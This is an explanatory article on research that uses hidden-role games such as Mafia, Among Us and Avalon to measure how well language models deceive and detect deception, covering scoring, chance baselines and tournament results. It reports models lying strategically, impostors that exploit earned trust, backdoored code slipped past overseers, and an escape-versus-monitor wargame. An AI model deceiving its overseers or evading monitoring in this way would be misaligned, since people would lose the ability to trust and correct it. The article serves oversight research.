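# Using hidden-role games to study how well AI systems detect deception by other AIs

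## How hidden-role games test lie detection

Hidden-role games, or social deduction games, are party games in which a few players secretly work against the rest. Those few know who is who, while everyone else knows only their own role and has to find the enemy by talking, watching what people do and voting. Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, created the best-known example, Mafia, in 1986. Werewolf is the same game with a different story, and Avalon, Among Us and Hoodwinked are similar games that came later.

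Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play hidden-role games. Models in the hidden minority must deceive the others to survive, and models in the majority must detect the deception, so a single set of games measures both abilities. Most of this work pits AI against AI, as *RogueAI* (2026) observes, though *RogueAI* itself describes a game in which a human does the detecting. The research is relevant to supervision because developers have begun to use some models to monitor others, and a monitor is of little use if a dishonest model can deceive it. Researchers still dispute whether AI judges catch AI liars better than people do, and whether skill at a party game carries over to supervision.

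### The four games

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) uses a game of Mafia with ten language-model players, two of them mafia and eight bystanders. During the day, everyone talks for two and a half minutes and then votes. The player with the most votes is eliminated, with ties settled at random. At night, the mafia confer in private and choose a bystander to kill. Mafia players know every role from the start, while bystanders know only their own and those of eliminated players. The bystanders win when no mafia remain, and the mafia win when they make up at least half of the survivors. Many versions give special powers to some players in the majority. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) uses an eight-player game of Werewolf with two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer who secretly learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one player from the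 night's attack.

Avalon is a game for five to ten players in which nobody is eliminated. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) sets it up for five language models or simple bots, three good and two evil. The group attempts up to five quests. For each quest, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If the team is approved, its members secretly choose "pass" or "fail". One fail is usually enough for the quest to fail, and all the players see how many fails there were but not who chose them. Evil wins if three quests fail. The evil players know each other, while the ordinary good players, called Servants, know only their own side. One good player, Merlin, knows exactly who is evil but has to hide this knowledge, because after three successful quests an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at Merlin's identity, and a correct guess wins the game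 for evil.

Among Us is a video game about a crew with saboteurs, called impostors, aboard. The impostors know each other, while each crewmate knows only its own role. In their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) run a text version with five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates move around a map finishing tasks. Impostors can only fake tasks, but they can also kill and slip away through vents. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players hold three rounds of discussion and vote on whom to remove. The crew wins by finishing all its tasks or voting out both impostors. The impostors win if they outnumber the crew or if 50 steps pass before either side has won.

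*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) introduces a smaller game of the same kind. In the sample prompts, four players are locked in a house, and one is a killer whose identity the other three don't know. The house has four rooms and a hidden key. If other players are in the room when the killer murders someone, their next prompts include the killer's name. After each murder, the survivors each make one statement and then vote simultaneously on whom to banish. Innocent players win by escaping or banishing the killer, while the killer must murder the others without being banished.

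### Why researchers chose them

Outside a game, it is hard to prove that a model has lied because a researcher would have to know what the model believed at the time. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had to set three criteria for belief before they could label anything in *Telling FIBS*, a study of lie detectors that read a model's internal activations. In a hidden-role game, the software assigns the roles and keeps the record, so researchers can check every accusation against a known answer. *AVCORP* (2026), a project to build training data for deception detectors, calls the games natural testbeds because their rules create an information gap between the two sides.

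The rules also lead models to lie without being told to. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave their players only the rules, with no examples of deceit or deceptive personalities to act out, and the impostors still came up with their own deceptions. By contrast, the Werewolf prompts of Agarwal and colleagues direct the Werewolves to mislead the others, and the Avalon prompt of Light and colleagues lists deception among the skills that matter for winning. Even the rules alone probably hint at deception, since, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, the models' training data likely included material about Among Us, where deceit helps impostors win.

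Hidden-role games can also test the same model as both truth-seeker and deceiver. Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Game Arena, a public platform where models compete, in February 2026. Kelly (2026) gives this dual role as a reason in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, and adds that researchers can study a model's ability to manipulate without the risks of real use. The games should also stay useful for longer than a fixed set of test questions, because they get harder as the opponents improve.

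Hidden-role games appeal to safety researchers as an analogy for overseeing deceptive AI. The hidden enemy, or informed minority, stands for a deceptive model, which pursues an aim its users would reject and has information about its own conduct that they lack. The uninformed majority stands for the overseers, who outnumber the suspect and can remove it but must judge it by what it says and does. This is close to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how weaker supervisors can check the work of stronger AI systems. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso relate their crewmates' results to AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if the supervised model tries to get around them. They also see the impostor who behaves well early on and exploits the trust later as a small-scale version of a model that cooperates only until it is safe to stop. They acknowledge that deception may work differently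 outside the game.

### Lying and deception

To lie is to assert something one believes to be false. In one of the games that O'Gara reports, a player named Lena kills Bryce in the hallway while Sally looks on. When Sally accuses her, Lena replies, "I was in the bathroom the whole time." Deception is broader than lying and includes saying anything, true or false, or doing anything in order to cause a false belief. An impostor in Among Us who stands at a console and pretends to work on a task asserts nothing, but anyone who walks past is more likely to take the impostor for a crewmate. Lena's alibi and the fake task are both strategic deception, because the player chooses each for its expected effect on what others believe, in pursuit of a goal.

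A Villager who sincerely accuses the wrong player has made an honest error and has not lied. A speaker who asserts something they believe to be false has lied even if the statement turns out to be true, a case that Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly allow for. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as an intentional false statement but give hallucination, a model's confident mistake, as an example of lying without deception, which does not fit their definition very well.

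Hidden-role games are attractive for testing lie detection because each player's true role is known, but which statements count as deceptive depends partly on the study's definition. Hollinsworth and colleagues count only statements that the model believes to be false, which leaves out misleading truths. Kao and colleagues treat everything a mafia player says as a lie because the role is deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues have each speaker privately label its own statements, with separate categories for omission, distortion, misdirection and fabrication. Suppose a mafia player truthfully says that Kim has been quiet all day. Hollinsworth and colleagues would not count the remark as deceptive, Kao and colleagues would, and Agarwal and colleagues would if the speaker labeled it as misdirection.

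### Judges and measures

The judge in a lie detection test can be a player in the game or an outsider who reads the record afterwards. A player judge can question suspects and vote, and it knows at least that it is innocent itself. But it also has to stay alive, and it may vote with the crowd for tactical reasons. An outside judge has no stake in the result and cannot ask questions. Kao and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, as an outside judge. It read the daytime talk up to a given day, with the roles of eliminated players blanked out, and named two suspects. Agarwal and colleagues used player judges, which rated every public statement by the other players as it was made.

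Win rate, the share of games that a side wins, is the easiest score to collect but the hardest to interpret, because everything that happens in a game affects it. Correct votes measure detection more directly. O'Gara records how often innocent players vote for the killer, with separate figures for eyewitnesses and everyone else. Instead of using votes, Light and colleagues ask each Servant which side every player is on and score the answers as deduction accuracy. A Servant who called all five players good would score 60% on this measure without detecting any deception, because three of the five are good.

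Statement accuracy is the share of single statements that a judge correctly labels honest or deceptive. It combines two kinds of error, so researchers usually break it down. Precision is the share of flagged statements that were deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive statements that the judge flagged. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that the judge wrongly flagged. In the counts that Agarwal and colleagues give for the Villager role, 283 judgments flagged a statement as deceptive, and 231 of them matched the speaker's private label, so precision is 231/283, or 82%. Speakers had privately labeled their statements deceptive in 379 cases, so recall is 231/379, or 61%.

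Those numbers are less impressive given the base rate, the share of cases that were deceptive, which was 73% (379 of 521). A judge that flagged every statement without reading it would have had 73% precision, 100% recall and 73% accuracy. The models' accuracy, by the same counts, was 62%. They also flagged 52 of the 142 honest cases, a false positive rate of 37%.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate of deception. For a judge that gives a graded suspicion score instead of a yes or no, it is the probability that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not set the threshold for flagging a case, so it does not show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use.

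Elo ratings come from chess. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso give each model one rating for its games as impostor ("Deception Elo") and another for its games as crewmate ("Detection Elo"), both starting at 1500. Before a game, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rc − Ri)/400))

where Ri is the impostor's rating and Rc the average rating of the crewmates. Afterwards the impostor's rating moves by 32 × (S − E), with S equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. At equal ratings E is one half and a win earns 16 points. An impostor with a 400-point lead has odds of 10 to 1, so a win earns it about 3 points and a loss costs about 29. Unlike a bare win rate, then, Elo takes account of who the opponents were. It still rests entirely on wins, and "detection" is a generous name for a rating that a crew can raise by finishing its tasks.

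### What guessing would score

Interpreting any of these scores requires a chance baseline, the result that random guessing would reach given the number of players and hidden enemies. For example, the outside judge must name two mafia among ten players. Ten players form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs, and the eight bystanders form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs without mafia. Two random guesses therefore hit at least one mafia player with probability 1 − 28/45 = 37.8%, and both with probability 1/45 = 2.2%. Kao and colleagues simulated a million random guesses and got 37.77% and 2.20%. They used a separate baseline of 40.29% and 2.64% for the human games in their comparison because those games had slightly fewer players on average.

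A judge who is also a player has an advantage, because an innocent player can rule itself out. The right-hand columns below repeat the calculation with one fewer candidate. All the figures are for the start of a game, before any death or quest has revealed information.

| Game | Players (hidden enemies) | Outside judge: at least one | Outside judge: both | Innocent player: at least one | Innocent player: both |
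|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 10 (2) | 37.8% | 2.2% | 41.7% | 2.8% |
| Werewolf | 8 (2) | 46.4% | 3.6% | 52.4% | 4.8% |
| Among Us | 7 (2) | 52.4% | 4.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Avalon | 5 (2) | 70.0% | 10.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

In five-player Avalon, a Servant who picks two of the other four players at random will include an evil player five times in six. Hoodwinked has a single killer, but after the first murder in a four-player game, an innocent survivor has only two suspects (if nobody has escaped), so a random guess finds the killer half the time.

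### Winning without catching a lie

The majority can also win without detecting any lies. In Hoodwinked, for example, a player who witnesses a killing learns the killer's name from the game itself and doesn't need to work it out from the discussion. The innocents can also win by finding the key in Hoodwinked or finishing their tasks in Among Us.

Avalon rewards process of elimination. If players 1 and 2 go on a quest and it receives one fail vote, at least one of them is evil, whatever they say afterwards. Light and colleagues wrote a bot, the naive Servant, that relies only on this kind of reasoning. It lists every possible assignment of good and evil, rules out those that contradict the quest results, and supports the team most likely to have no evil players. It ignores discussion and voting records. With similarly simple bots in every seat, good won 38.2% of 1,000 games. When GPT-3.5 replaced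 one Servant bot and could join in the discussion, good won 22.2%, though over far fewer games.

Investigators such as the Seer also let players identify liars without having to detect their lies. In *Mafia*, a mathematical study of the game, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel proved that in a large enough game with no detective, a mafia somewhat bigger than the square root of the number of players is practically certain to win. With one detective, the mafia needs to be a fixed fraction of all the players to stand a chance. The citizens in that proof vote at random until the detective has something to report. If several players claim to be the detective, the citizens vote them all out, so the mafia has no reason to make a false claim.

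In the Avalon games of Light and colleagues, evil players often revealed themselves despite prompts telling them not to. One Assassin mistook a Servant for a fellow evil player and publicly recommended that Servant for "dedication to the cause of Evil". The good side can also play well and still lose. When GPT-3.5 played every role, evil won 83.3% of the games, and 35% of all games ended with the Assassin identifying Merlin after the good side had already completed its three quests.

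That leaves luck, which is large enough to calculate. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, asked how often the mafia would win if every daytime vote fell on a random player. Let w(n, m) be the mafia's chance with n players left, m of them mafia. The vote removes a citizen with probability (n − m)/n and a mafia member with probability m/n, and the night then removes one more citizen, so

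w(n, m) = ((n − m)/n) × w(n − 2, m) + (m/n) × w(n − 2, m − 1)

For ten players and two mafia this becomes 0.8 × w(8, 2) + 0.2 × w(8, 1), or 0.8 × 0.547 + 0.2 × 0.273, which gives the mafia a 49% chance of winning. Citizens who vote at random therefore win about half their games. Adding citizens can also help the mafia. With random voting, a lone mafia member wins 37.5% of four-player games but 40.6% of nine-player games.

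The 49% figure assumes that the mafia must outnumber the citizens to win. Kao and colleagues let the mafia win with equal numbers, and under that rule the same recurrence gives the mafia a 78% win rate. The rule alone accounts for the 29-point difference, so a mafia win rate of 70% would suggest skilled deception under the first rule but alert citizens under the second.

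## Experiments that isolate the effect of discussion

Win rates reflect more than lie detection, so some researchers have tried to isolate the effect of discussion by changing it and keeping everything else the same. In Hoodwinked, O'Gara ran some of the games in silence. A later game, Mini-Mafia, reduces Mafia to one argument between a liar and a player who knows the truth, and a third player chooses between them. In 2026, a much larger experiment compared silence with two ways of organizing a discussion.

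### Hoodwinked with and without discussion

O'Gara ran the Hoodwinked experiments in 2023 with four OpenAI models, now several generations old: GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In games with discussion, each survivor can make a statement of up to 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) before the vote. In silent games, the survivors vote without hearing from one another.

When GPT-3.5 controlled every player, the players banished the killer in 32% of 100 games without discussion and 43% of 100 games with it. When Curie controlled every player, the rates were 33% and 55%. Guessing would succeed at most a quarter of the time. In a four-player game, three players are alive after the first murder, and since the killer votes for someone else, both innocents have to vote for the killer. If each guesses between two suspects, that happens one time in four. If they fail, they can't banish the killer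 later, because after another death the votes of the last innocent and the killer cancel out. The players who couldn't discuss therefore did a little better than guessing, presumably because some of them had seen the murder.

The gain for Curie is too large to be a fluke. For GPT-3.5, a difference of 11 points between two sets of 100 games would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence that discussion helped is weaker.

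The overall improvement combines two opposite effects. Eyewitnesses already know who the killer is, so a discussion can only mislead them, while the other players have little other evidence. O'Gara reports that discussion raised the non-witnesses' voting accuracy by 22 percentage points. Eyewitnesses played by Curie voted correctly 82% of the time without discussion but only 70% of the time with it. Those played by GPT-3.5 identified the killer every time in both conditions.

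The drop among Curie's eyewitnesses is the paper's most striking result, because it suggests that the killer could use a few dozen words to talk players out of something they knew for certain. But it probably rests on very few votes. Across all the match-ups, killers committed about 1.4 murders per game, and only about a fifth of the murders had an eyewitness. At those rates, 100 games would contain fewer than 30 witnessed murders, and a 12-point drop in a sample that small could easily be chance.

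The non-witnesses' gain is also not clear evidence of lie detection. When Sally says she saw Lena kill Bryce, Tim may vote for Lena because he finds her denial unconvincing or just because he goes along with the first accusation he hears. If nobody saw the murder, the discussion contains no direct evidence against anyone.

### Stronger models as killers

O'Gara also paired each model as the killer with each model as the innocents, and played 50 or 100 games of each of the 16 match-ups. The table gives the share of games in which the innocents banished the killer.

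| Innocents | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara concludes that more advanced models are better killers, because innocents banished the more advanced killer less often in 18 of 24 comparisons. Each comparison is between two models that played the killer against the same innocents. Four models make six pairs of killers, and each pair was compared on four sets of innocents. On average, the innocents banished the less advanced killer in 51% of games and the more advanced one in 36%.

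Of the 18, 16 compare a GPT-3 model (Ada or Curie) with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and every comparison of that kind went as predicted. The other eight comparisons were between Ada and Curie or between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and only two of them went as predicted. Curie did worse than Ada as the killer against three of the four sets of innocents. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 against two sets and tied against a third, and O'Gara acknowledges that GPT-3.5 did better on most measures. Each match-up had 50 games, so the margin of error on a difference between two cells is almost 20 points, and many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

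This is evidence of one jump after GPT-3, which is a much weaker finding than deception growing steadily with capability. The jump may not be specific to deception, because OpenAI designed the later models for conversation and they may have understood the game better. The models also improved as innocents. Averaged over the four models that played the killer, Ada and Curie caught the killer in 30% and 34% of games, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so in 57% and 53%. Researchers have since run large tournaments to find out whether deception or detection improves faster.

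O'Gara argues that the better killers owed their success to persuasion. They waited longer before their first murder in 75% of comparisons, but were hardly less likely to kill in front of a witness (20% of murders against 21%) and killed about as many people. Their advantage was mainly among players who had not seen the murder. These players were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons, while eyewitnesses were less likely to do so in only 55%.

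That argument works by elimination. A direct test would repeat every match-up without discussion to see whether the advantage disappeared, but O'Gara reports such games only for Curie and GPT-3.5, each playing against itself. In those games, the killer's chance of being banished was 33% for Curie and 32% for GPT-3.5. This fits the idea that the models differ mostly in how they talk, although the comparison changes the model for the killer and the other players at once.

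### Mini-Mafia

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed Mini-Mafia, a game in which one player always knows who the killer is. In Hoodwinked, by contrast, whether anyone sees the murder depends on chance. Mini-Mafia has four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso always kills a villager, and the detective always investigates the mafioso and learns the truth. The three survivors then have a single day. They each send two messages of up to 200 characters, in random order, and then vote without seeing one another's votes. The town wins if it arrests the mafioso, and a random draw settles ties.

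The detective normally votes for the mafioso and the mafioso for the detective, which leaves the decision to the villager. The villager knows that one of the other two is the mafioso but has no evidence apart from what they say. A villager who guessed would be right half the time.

Costa and Vicente describe each model with three numbers. As the mafioso it has a deception score m, as the detective it has a score d for getting the truth across, and as the villager it has a sensitivity v to the difference between the other two. If p is the mafia's chance of winning, then

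logit(p) = v × (m − d)

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

The formula follows from three assumptions:

- Only the gap between m and d matters, whatever their separate values.
- If the gap is zero, the villager is equally likely to vote either way.
- If v is zero, the villager is equally likely to vote either way, however large the gap.

Write x for the gap m − d, and suppose that logit(p) is some smooth function of v and x. When v and x are small, any such function is approximately

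a + bv + cx + ev² + gvx + hx²

A probability of one half has a logit of 0, so the expression must equal 0 whenever x is 0, whatever v is. This means a, b and e must all be 0. The expression must also equal 0 whenever v is 0, so c and h must be 0 too. Only gvx remains, and a suitable choice of units makes g equal to 1.

Costa and Vicente fix the units by setting the average m to 0 and the average v to 1. If the mafioso is one unit better than the detective (m − d = 1) and the villager is average, the mafia wins with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the villager is twice as sensitive, the probability rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

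| Villager's sensitivity | Mafia wins if the detective leads by 1 | Mafia wins if they are level | Mafia wins if the mafioso leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| v = 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| v = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

When the liar argues better than the truth-teller, a more sensitive villager does worse, because v measures how strongly the villager responds to the more convincing speaker, whether or not that speaker is honest. A villager who ignored both speakers would be right half the time.

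Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, regularly lost the argument when it played the detective. In 69.9% of those games it never revealed its role. It lost between 72 and 83 of every 100 games, depending on which model played the other two roles. Even Grok 3 Mini, the most sensitive villager in the study, lost 72 games out of 100 alongside it. But Costa and Vicente never tested several villagers with the same weak detective and the same strong liar, so whether sensitivity makes a villager lose more often remains untested.

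### How well the formula fits

The study covers ten models, and testing every combination of models across the three roles would have taken 1,000 configurations. Costa and Vicente ran 140, with 100 games of each, or 14,000 games in all. In every configuration they ran, the same model played at least two of the three roles, so they have not tested the formula on a game between three different models.

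They estimated 30 numbers from the results, three for each model, and checked them with five-fold cross-validation. They estimated the numbers from four fifths of the data, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. They acknowledge errors where the formula gives one side a high chance of winning. These errors are to be expected, because the derivation drops every term that matters only when v or the gap is large. A simpler scoring method, which averages each model's results after adjusting for the other players, gave similar rankings, but it uses the same games, so it could not reveal a problem with them.

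The published win counts also include a case that fits the formula badly. If the mafioso and the detective stay the same, all villagers with a positive v should have win rates on the same side of 50%. But when Mistral 7B, another small model, played both of those roles, Grok 3 Mini won 70 out of 100 games as the villager and Claude Opus 4.1 won only 43. Opus won between 62 and 93 games when other models played the two roles, so by the formula it should have won about 60 or more with Mistral 7B.

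A transcript with Claude Sonnet 4 as the villager may help explain why. Mistral, playing a detective named Charlie, never announced what it had learned. It also described the suspect as "the only other active player besides Charlie and myself", as though Charlie were someone else. Sonnet treated this as suspicious and voted against the detective, but the odd wording was a sign of a weak model, not of lying. A single sensitivity number can't capture this kind of mistake, because the mistake depends on which model is speaking.

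### What the successful villagers did

Grok 3 Mini, which Costa and Vicente describe as lightweight, voted for the mafioso in 85.7% of its games as the villager. Claude Sonnet 4, which they call a frontier model, did so in 50.6%, about the rate expected by chance. Over all 14,000 games, the town won 64.6%.

According to Costa and Vicente, the successful villagers mostly believed the first player who claimed to be the detective and accused someone. The real detective knows who the mafioso is and has every reason to announce it. A mafioso who made the first accusation would have to choose between two players without knowing which was the detective. If the mafioso accused the villager, the villager would know the accusation was false. Most mafiosi therefore wait for the detective to accuse them and then accuse the detective in return.

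Sonnet 4 often failed to use this rule. In one game, the detective accused the mafioso immediately. Sonnet asked why the detective had investigated that player and called the mafioso's reply defensive. It said it was leaning toward believing the detective, but then voted to arrest the detective.

DeepSeek V3.1, playing a villager named Diana, made a different mistake. The mafioso, Alice, answered the real detective's accusation by claiming to be the detective herself and to have found that Diana was a villager. Diana knew she was a villager and took this as confirmation of Alice's story. But with only three players left, Alice could work out Diana's role by elimination as soon as the real detective spoke up, so being right about it didn't show that Alice was the detective.

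A villager can therefore score very well in Mini-Mafia without noticing anything dishonest in the mafioso's words. The 85.7% result shows that Grok 3 Mini usually worked out who would have reason to speak first. This reasoning about incentives is useful, but it is only one part of lie detection.

The instructions may also have influenced the ranking. Players had to begin their reply with the name of the player they were voting for, and could add their reasoning only afterwards. This suits a model like Grok 3 Mini, which reasons before it replies, but Costa and Vicente ran GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning.

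They tested how much the instructions affected the deception scores by replacing a prompt of about 800 words with one of 12. In a further test, they also extended the discussion from two rounds to eight. The new scores correlated at about 0.5 with the original ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With a correlation of that size, a model's ranking could change considerably when the prompt changes.

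### Names and speaking order

Mini-Mafia is simple enough to reveal influences unrelated to honesty, such as players' names. Costa and Vicente named the players Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana. Players named Bob won 56.0% of their games and players named Diana 53.8%, a difference of 2.2 points with a standard error of about 0.7. The names had no connection to the roles, so this is a small bias in whom the models trust. They also report a mild bias toward male names, but that difference is 0.4 points and could easily be noise.

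Speaking order mattered more. The mafioso won 41.5% of games when speaking last, compared with 35.4% overall, and the detective won 71.7%, compared with 64.6% overall. The order made almost no difference for the villager.

Speaking last probably helps because nobody has time to answer the speaker's claim. Llama 3.1 8B won only one game in 100 as the mafioso against a town of Grok 3 Minis. In the transcript of that win, the detective correctly accused Llama, but the Grok villager kept asking why the detective had chosen that suspect. Llama then spoke last, called the detective the mafioso, and won the villager's vote.

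Speaking first can give a model more influence than speaking last. *When Order Matters* (2026) examines debates in which one strong model and two weak ones take turns before settling on an answer by majority. The strong model had 21 points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group's answers were also more accurate. In such debates, an early answer can shape what everyone says afterwards. Researchers who want to compare models therefore need to vary the speaking order and play enough games for its effects to average out.

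### What three players leave out

Costa and Vicente describe their deception score as a measure of adversarial persuasion. The mafioso has to win one short argument, but doesn't have to plan a deception or keep a story consistent over several days. It also has no second mafioso to provide an alibi or join in an accusation.

The villager's job is also unusually simple. One of the two other players knows the truth and usually tells it, and the other is certain to be an enemy. In ordinary Mafia, most accusations are guesses, and an innocent player can look suspicious without anyone lying. Mini-Mafia also doesn't provide a separate false positive rate, because a villager who trusts the liar nearly always votes against the detective. The game therefore can't be used to identify a judge that suspects everyone.

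The ten models all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the strongest models of 2026. The rankings are therefore best read as results for those ten models. The newest experiment on discussion uses a different, much larger game.

### Silence, turn-taking and simultaneous talk

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, analyzed 7,416 games of Mafia played by groups of 8 to 100 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The basic game has no detective, so the citizens have only the discussion, the voting record and the night's deaths to go on. Huang and Xiao compared three versions of the day. The players either all write their statements at the same time, speak in turn after seeing what others have said that day, or vote in silence. Nearly all the comparisons use the same role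 assignments in each version.

The measure, called "tilt", compares the players' votes with random ones. With 3 mafia among 16 players, a random vote removes a mafia member 3/16, or 19%, of the time. Tilt is how far the players' votes shift the logit of that chance. A tilt of 0 matches random voting, and a tilt of +1 would raise the 19% to 39%. A negative tilt means that the group removes citizens more often than a random vote would.

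Huang and Xiao compared simultaneous talk with silence in nine combinations of group size and mafia size. Citizens did better with simultaneous talk in all nine, by 0.35 to 1.05 on this scale. With 5 mafia among 46 players, they won 70% of games with simultaneous talk and 29% in silence. An extra turn for private planning did not produce a similar gain in the two sets of players tested, which suggests that the benefit came from hearing other players and not just from having more time to think.

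Silent groups did clearly worse than blind chance in six of the nine combinations, and with 5 mafia among 16 players the citizens won just 2.8% of games. Even without talking, the mafia can coordinate their votes and choose whom to kill at night. Either could explain this result, and Huang and Xiao did not run the experiments that would separate them. Because the mafia can still influence a silent game, comparing games with and without discussion doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of deception.

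Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when players took turns speaking. Turn-taking beat silence in only three of the nine combinations and did worse than simultaneous talk in seven. Landslide votes were about as common in both kinds of discussion, but they targeted the mafia 2.53 times as often as chance with simultaneous talk, compared with 1.08 times with turn-taking. Huang and Xiao find that players who take turns tend to follow earlier speakers, so a large majority may reflect little more than the opinion of whoever started it.

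Hoodwinked and Mini-Mafia both use turn-taking, but discussion still helped in Hoodwinked, most likely because some of its players have seen the murder. If an eyewitness speaks first, the other players spread the truth by following them, whereas in Huang and Xiao's basic game the first speaker is either guessing or lying.

More talk does not necessarily help either. In groups of 70, players who each read eight statements a day found the mafia less often than silent players did. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of 1,100 games of Among Us, found that the frequency and length of discussion had little or no effect on who won. But those games all allowed discussion, and a new round of discussion began only when someone reported a body or called a meeting, so the amount of talk depended on how the game was already going.

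Huang and Xiao also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, take over the mafia roles against a town of Haiku players, and the town's win rate fell by 22 percentage points. This fits O'Gara's view that more capable models make better killers, but the result comes from only 30 games and its margin of error runs from 2 to 42 points.

In the first games with simultaneous talk, 91% of citizens announced that they were citizens, but only 30% of the mafia did. This difference was apparently the main clue that helped citizens find the mafia, and the first day's votes picked out mafia members three times as often as chance would. Outright lying was rare in the games as a whole, and mafia players who claimed to be citizens were more likely to lose the vote than those who didn't.

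That clue disappeared when players began rewriting private strategy notes after each game and carrying them into the next. Within two rounds of rewriting, the citizens had stopped announcing their role, perhaps because the mafia tended to kill players who did. In later tests with 16 players, groups that carried notes from 60 successive games found the mafia less often than groups that started without notes.

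## Tournaments between models, and whether lying improves faster than lie detection

O'Gara's match-ups in Hoodwinked left open whether models get better at lying faster than they get better at catching liars. If they do, each new generation will be harder to supervise, even by supervisors of the same generation. Two larger studies in 2025 reached opposite conclusions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that newer models had improved as impostors in Among Us but hardly at all as crewmates. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that both skills rose with general ability in Mafia, and that detection rose faster.

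### Among Us: better impostors, similar crewmates

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. They assigned models at random to the seven seats in each game, so most teams were a mixture of models. On average, each model filled about 230 impostor seats and 570 crewmate seats.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had much higher Deception Elo ratings than other models. In Detection Elo, however, small models and non-reasoning models did about as well as the most advanced ones. Deception ratings rose with release date, but detection ratings did not.

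An example shows how the ratings work in mixed teams. Suppose two impostors rated 1700 and 1400 face five crewmates rated 1600, 1550, 1500, 1450 and 1400, whose average is 1500. The stronger impostor's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((1500 − 1700)/400)) = 76%

and the weaker impostor's is 36%. If the impostors win, the stronger one gains 32 × (1 − 0.76), or about 8 points, and the weaker one gains about 20. If they lose, the stronger one drops 24 points and the weaker one 12.

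The two impostors always win or lose together, but the formula gives them different chances of winning because it ignores each one's partner. The weaker impostor gains 20 points for a win even if its partner told all the lies. Random seating evens this out over many games, but it doesn't fix a second problem with mixed teams, which affects crewmates more than impostors.

### Mafia: better detectors

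Engels and colleagues used a simpler game, with five villagers, one mafioso and no special roles. Each day has three rounds of discussion, and everyone speaks once per round in random order. The villagers win by voting out the mafioso, and the mafioso wins when only one villager is left.

The researchers tested 14 models, with one model playing all five villagers and another (or the same one) playing the mafioso, and recorded the win rate for every pairing. They then searched for the set of ratings that best predicted all the win rates under the same Elo formula, with both roles rated on one scale. Because they didn't update ratings after each game, the order of the games has no effect. If a model's villagers are rated 1450 and the mafioso 1550, the villagers should win 36% of the time. If they actually win half their games, the fit moves the two ratings closer together, as far as the other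 results allow.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured roughly by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at any game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once further ability no longer helps. They first tested this on a counting game with a known perfect strategy, for which the models wrote programs to play. The programs' ratings fit the expected pattern fairly well, with some deviations among the weaker models.

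In Mafia, models with higher Chatbot Arena scores played better both as mafiosi and as villagers. Both skills rose roughly linearly with the score over the range of models tested, but skill as a villager rose faster.

### Three other tests of oversight

Engels and colleagues repeated the exercise with three other contests between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. The results varied too much for either answer from the party games to hold in general.

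In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge without access to the source text picks the winner. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not. This makes sense because a more persuasive model is also more persuasive when it argues for the true answer. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, ratings were mostly flat for both roles.

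In Backdoor Code, a model alters a working program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on one input the model has chosen. The overseer inspects the code five times and takes the majority verdict. Attackers improved much faster than overseers, but stronger attackers were only better at producing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models. The attackers' ratings therefore rose steeply because of programming skill, even though they look like a measure of deception.

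In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while another monitors it. Each side submits five actions a month, and a third model narrates the outcome and decides after five months whether the AI escaped. Models with greater general ability were better monitors but mostly not better escapers. Escapers used similar strategies regardless of ability. The narrator's verdict is also weak evidence about real escapes.

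| Contest | Skill of the deceiver or attacker | Skill of the overseer | Estimated success of nested oversight at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
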